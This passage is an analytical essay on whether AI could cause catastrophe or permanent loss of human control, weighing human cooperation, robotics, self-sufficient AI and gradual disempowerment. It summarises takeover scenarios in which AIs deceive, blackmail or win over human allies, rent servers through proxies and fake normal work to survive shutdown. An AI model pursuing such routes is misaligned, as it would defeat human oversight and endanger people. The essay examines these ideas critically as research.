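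The flash crash affected a whole country's markets, but it was short, and the exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades. A financial failure can damage institutions for years, as the 2008 crisis did. People's decisions mainly caused that crisis, so it shows how much damage a financial failure could do, but not that machines are likely to cause one.

NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, a tenth of the financial loss defined as a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey. An attack that disabled payments or power for months would threaten society, but no attack by AI agents has done anything similar. Misuse could cause the widest range of harm, because a person can choose the target, learn from failure and try again, and because a released pathogen could repeat some of the harm the plague did. The biology trial provides no good evidence that the models of mid-2025 would enable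 a novice to carry out such an attack, but it cannot rule out that newer models would enable an expert to do so.

The first premise fails as a general rule because the plague threatened society without modelling it. Whether AI can do the same without modelling social interaction remains unproven, but nothing in these four routes makes it impossible.

None of these cases alone shows an existential threat. At least half of Europe survived the Black Death, the markets reopened, and Maersk rebuilt its network. To cause human extinction, a disaster would have to reach even people who were isolated, warned and trying to escape it. For a loss of control to be permanent, every later attempt to reverse it would have to fail. People would have time to respond to much of this, so the reply about planned opposition is stronger here than against a car crash or a sudden fall in prices.

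## Whether lasting control would require human cooperation

A loss of control is permanent only if whoever takes power can keep it, and human rulers have always needed many people to do so. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the parliament. An AI that seized power would need people for much more than fighting, because people also mine the metals in its chips, run the power stations and drive the lorries that bring spare parts.

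Lawless and Sofge did not make this argument, but it is the best case for their unstated premise that a threat requires a model of social interaction. In steps, it runs:

1. To keep power, an AI needs electricity, chips, repairs and transport for as long as it rules.
2. Machines cannot provide these without human workers.
3. If the AI ruled against people's interests, enough of these workers would stop work or sabotage it.
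4. To prevent this, the AI would have to persuade, pay, deceive or frighten them, year after year.
5. It could not do so without a model of how people respond to it and to one another.
6. So lasting control requires a model of social interaction.

Unlike today's machines, a germ doesn't need people to keep the power stations running, so the plague is not a counterexample. But the second premise describes present machines and may not hold for later ones. The third could fail if the workers don't know whom they are working for or can't act together.

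The fifth depends on how the AI gets people to help it. An employer who pays good wages on time can staff a power station without understanding the staff well, but preventing a revolt takes more understanding. As in Granovetter's crowd, one worker's refusal may lead to a general strike or to nothing, depending on how many others must refuse before each worker joins in. A ruler who doesn't know these thresholds has to guess or use more force than necessary.

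In this argument, "modeling" people means acting on them successfully. AI has already persuaded strangers better than professional canvassers did, though only in short conversations. Nobody has tested whether an AI could keep millions of unwilling people at work for years.

### Where an AI might find help

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described an AI with "cognitive superpowers". Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) lists them as research on better AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, and developing weapons. Manipulation is only one of the six, and AI research could lead to the others. An AI that was poor with people but excellent at AI research might build a successor that was good with them. The lack of social skill would then be temporary, unless Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine can acquire such skill.

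Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes and co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the danger did not depend on superintelligence. He imagined an AI that could do whatever a person can do by working remotely from a computer, and no more. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it. If training takes an amount C, and one copy uses an amount c in a year, the same computing power can run this many copies for a year:

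N = C / c

Karnofsky assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036. He estimated, from a report by Ajeya Cotra, that there would be several hundred million copies of it, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

To survive an attempt to switch them off, AIs would need their own servers and land, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". He suggests they could get these through human allies, whom they might deceive, blackmail or win over with honest promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent the servers in their own names, so the authorities might see only an ordinary business. The AIs could also use a company's servers for something else while faking signs of normal work.

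Karnofsky asks his readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he leaves their motives for later essays. But coordination also requires ability. The coding agents in *CooperBench* did worse in pairs than alone, and the attack on Hugging Face needed only loose cooperation. Hundreds of millions of AIs planning a revolt in secret would have to be very good at managing their interdependence, even if they understood people no better than an ordinary colleague does.

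In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if everyone suddenly died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself. But Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over before becoming self-sufficient and keep people for the physical work, or manipulate or coerce them into building the missing machines.

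Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects superintelligent AI to run an economy of robots. According to Rodriguez, the AI might first coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones, as an intermediate step. Whoever built such an economy first would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so people would have their own reasons to help.

| Account | Skill with people | Force | Cooperation |
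|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Superhuman manipulation, one ability among six | New weapons | Allies won by manipulation or wealth |
| Karnofsky | About that of an ordinary person | Weapons and robots, once the AIs have a base | Bought, or obtained by deceit and threats |
| Cotra | Enough to direct or manipulate some people | Possible coercion of workers | Needed until machines can do all the work |
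| Kokotajlo | Enough to coach workers by phone | Military advantage from a robot economy | Given willingly by people who expect to gain |

All four accounts allow for human help at some stage, and they treat the need for it as an obstacle that an AI could overcome. How serious the obstacle is depends largely on how many people the AI needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep current AI systems going, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and driverless cars, does not dispute that guess.

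Suppose one in a thousand of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people would knowingly serve an AI that had seized power. Those 5 million would be too few to replace tens of millions of workers, and many would have the wrong skills. But if machines did so much of the work that 5,000 people were enough, the AI would have a thousand candidates for every job, and everyone else's refusal would hardly matter. Cotra similarly argues that a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious danger once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds.

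### What robots can do so far

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made, even on generous assumptions. The total included about 27,000 of SoftBank's Pepper robots, 19,000 of its smaller Nao robots and 53,000 robots for companionship and social contact, some of which the analysis probably counted twice. Only about a hundred were newer humanoids meant for factory work, such as Tesla's. In 2026 Cotra estimated production to be in the thousands or tens of thousands, and acknowledged that the robots were not yet very useful.

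She suspects that their software is the main problem, as it was with driverless cars. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder points out that industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but could not see or think. Amputees have farmed and welded using a hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Better software now lets robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

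Lee thinks that robots' bodies are also inadequate. Human hands are full of touch sensors that help them grip an object with just enough force to lift it without crushing it. Lee also contrasts the human body, which works for decades and heals when it is cut, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and robots are getting cheaper. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

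Repairs matter more if robots have to do them. Suppose a robot breaks down after every L days of work, and fixing it takes r days of another robot's work. The share of the working robots that have to do repairs is then:

f = r / L

If a robot breaks down once a week and another robot needs a day to repair it, one working robot in seven is always busy with repairs. If the repair takes more than a week, the robots cannot keep up even if they do nothing else. People currently provide the missing repair labor, so a robot that is good value for a factory may be useless to an AI operating without humans.

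People still do some of the warehouse work that looks simplest. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* cites a 2024 report in the *Wall Street Journal* that some jobs had proved too difficult for Amazon to automate fully. A person can look into a full container, find the right item and know how to pick it up. Lee expects companies to go on combining specialised machines with people, for example by having a person carry a box of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. A company could automate 99% of its work this way and still need somebody in every building.

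Driverless cars have made more progress. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Waymo's own researchers did the comparison, but it covers far more driving than Uber's test cars did. A car can evidently deal with pedestrians quite well without modelling much else about them.

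It took a long time to get there, though. According to Lee, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99%, which required a hundredfold reduction in failures. He adds that the company will need years to build enough cars and get permission to use them. Starship's small delivery robots also seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, carrying lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. There are many more now, but they are still not everywhere.

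Autonomous weapons can still depend on people. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking targets without a link to an operator. Unlike the unit in Moscow, such a drone cannot refuse an order to attack. But people had to build it, charge its battery, take it to the front and launch it. Autonomous weapons could therefore make soldiers' ability to refuse orders less of a safeguard long before robots could replace workers such as electricians, who could also refuse to cooperate.

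### How fast machines could build machines

Once AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies, the robots could help to build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly their number could double. One of its methods compares the value K of a factory's buildings and equipment with the value V that the factory produces in a year:

T = K / V

T is the number of years the factory needs to produce output worth as much as the factory itself. American manufacturing produced about $1 of value in 2022 for every $2 of buildings and equipment, so T is about two years. Forethought thinks abundant AI labour could make production two to four times as fast, which would reduce T to a year or less. Its second method starts from how long a robot takes to pay for itself, and also gives about a year or less. These figures are rough, since Forethought's overall conclusion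 is "a few years".

Binder uses more detailed data, from tables in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter needs electricity, ore and machines, and the industries that supply them need aluminium. Economists can use such tables to work out how fast all the industries could grow together without any running short of supplies. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for the time construction takes. If it reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

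The present economy grows much more slowly because new factories need workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots that could do the work would remove this limit even without any new technology.

These calculations assume an AI that can do all human cognitive work, which Binder says current systems are not close to doing. Moorhouse (2026), a commenter who reposted an interview with Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Binder's analyses show that such an explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what an automated economy could do with its inputs, not whether anybody will automate it.

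Binder's own account suggests that an AI would need more help from people in the first few years. The economy would start with few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Investors would bid for construction workers and machinery, and more people might work in factories during the boom. If those workers realised what they were building, they would have considerable power to stop it.

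A small amount of remaining human work could be a large obstacle to a hostile AI even if it did not limit growth. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those who had done the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. But if the remaining tasks were essential, the people who did them could stop production by refusing to work.

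Lee expects tasks that need a person to turn up all over the world, such as climbing a telephone pole, crawling under a floor to connect a cable, or being at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there gets stuck. He thinks it might well take decades to restart the world's chip factories if every employee in the industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also names chip factories as the main difficulty, but estimates that AI could build the necessary infrastructure in about a year.

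Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge, because chip production is profitable and too slow to meet demand. An AI might also learn it by trial and error, doing the job badly at first. This is plausible for chip factories, but companies have less reason to record what a repairman knows about one remote mine. She also mentions that superintelligent systems could do without ordinary robots by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves as bacteria do, though nobody can reliably predict when that would happen.

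Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

A rough calculation shows what Cotra's forecast would require. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, in ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and would have made about 20 million in total. Robots that worked around the clock could each replace several people, so 20 million might be enough to do the work of the tens of millions of people AI now needs. But this year's robots are not very useful, and each year until they are delays the result by about a year. The robots would also have to be in the right places and repair one another. Ten years looks optimistic, though not impossible. As of late 2026,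 machines clearly cannot maintain themselves without people, and Lee's reasons for doubt are mostly reasons to expect a delay.

### Lawless's twelve countries

Lawless thinks that the way free people organise themselves also protects against AI. In *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams*, he concludes that the advantages of interdependence "more than offset" existential threats. He argues that people who organise themselves freely can fit their roles to one another, while authoritarian rulers suppress this and replace it with orders, surplus staff and corruption.

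To support this, he compared twelve countries. Eight were at war or close to it (Iran, Israel, China, Taiwan, North Korea, South Korea, Russia and Ukraine), and four were in milder conflicts (Costa Rica, Haiti, the United States and Cuba). He took the United Nations' Human Development Index as his standard and calculated how four other measures correlated with it:

| Measure | Correlation with human development |
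|---|---|
| Economic output per person | 0.92 |
| Economic freedom | 0.92 |
| Low perceived corruption | 0.81 |
| Global Innovation Index | −0.71 |

The last figure is presumably negative because Lawless used countries' ranks, where first place is best. So in this sample, more developed countries tended to be richer, freer, less corrupt and more innovative.

The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, so it would correlate with output per person to some extent in any sample. Lawless also chose pairs with a strong contrast, such as North and South Korea, which tends to make correlations larger than they would be among countries in general. None of the measures shows how interdependent people are. A rich country may have freer institutions because it is rich, or its wealth and freer institutions may both result from a long peace.

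The two Koreas are better evidence than the correlations. They shared a language, a culture and a government until 1945, and have since become very different in wealth and freedom. Their political systems probably explain much of the difference, though we can't tell from one pair of countries which part of the system was responsible.

Lawless also tried to link the indices to deaths in war. He estimated that about five Russian soldiers had died for each Ukrainian soldier, and between 21 and 43 Hamas fighters for each Israeli soldier. From the five indices, he calculated a free country's "advantages", which added up to 28.39 and averaged 5.68. He matched the average to the Ukrainian ratio and the sum to the Israeli one, but gives no reason for treating the two wars differently. The sum of five numbers is always five times their average, so he had two very different figures to try against each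 ratio. He concedes that the data may be unreliable. Death tolls also depend on who is attacking and who has aircraft.

Even if every correlation reflected a real effect of freedom, the data would show only that some groups of people do better than others. None of the measures includes AI or the harm it causes, so the data can't show how any group would do against AI. An advantage over a human rival may not help against AI. South Korea's economy, for example, helps it greatly against North Korea, but its many computers also give an AI attacker more to break into.

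Researchers could test Lawless's claim more directly by randomly assigning many organisations either to choose their own division of work or to follow central orders, then staging the same simulated AI attack on all of them. If the freely organised groups noticed the attack sooner and recovered faster, that would support at least a small part of his claim. But the test would cover only attacks, and free competition could also weaken people's position even without an attack.

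### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

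In one of their examples, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply one, and the customer has money because someone finds the customer's own work worth paying for. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

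The same applies to states, which have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from wages. A general strike would cost it nearly $7 billion a month. If AI companies later paid almost all the tax and wages brought in only $5 billion a year, the same strike would cost about $0.4 billion a month. Citizens would have lost most of their bargaining power even though they still had the right to strike. Binder compares such states to those that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their people.

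Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually die out with its believers. In the most speculative part of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such beliefs in circulation without human believers, and produce new ones faster than people learn to resist them. They give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, which can now easily imitate it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney has done little harm.

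In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford basic necessities. The researchers think this could end in extinction.

Here the argument about cooperation fails at its third premise, that workers would refuse to go on. Each manager who replaces staff with AI may be acting sensibly, since a firm that keeps people in every decision could lose out to one that doesn't. Workers may help install the software, and customers may like the lower prices. Free competition, which Lawless regards as humanity's protection, drives this replacement.

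Voters could still object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose influence in one area would find it harder to resist in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws may make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback in this account all runs in one direction. He argues that societies reflect on what is happening to them, and that people form movements and countermovements. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. For example, a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe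 it and withdraw their money. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might therefore cause a major social conflict before the AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation and argue that these would become weaker. They also take expectations into account. If firms and students believe that AI will soon do a job, they may stop investing in the skills for it, which makes replacement more likely. As in Jedlička's bank example, expectations could affect the outcome, but in either direction. Fear of AI might lead to a ban, or to a rush to adopt it before a rival does. The objection shows that people would resist, but not whether they would succeed.

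Some existing societies also suggest that political rights can outlast economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remained one after oil made it rich. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norwegians still do almost all of Norway's work, and that pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. Neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed, but both suggest that strong institutions can survive a partial loss of the dependence that helped to create them, which would give people more time to respond.

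The kind of opposition Jedlička expects would be most effective early on, when the harm it was meant to prevent would still be hard to see. A strike by power station workers can force a government to negotiate, but the same strike may achieve nothing once machines run the stations.

Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI to plan or to understand a whole society, but some of it does require social skill. To replace managers, teachers and companions, AI systems would have to deal with people well enough for somebody to prefer them. If they could not, people would keep those jobs and some of the influence that comes with them. But most of the work in Binder's self-expanding economy is construction, machining and assembly, and he thinks its growth does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A state could therefore come to depend on machines for most of its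 income and weapons even if people still did the childcare.
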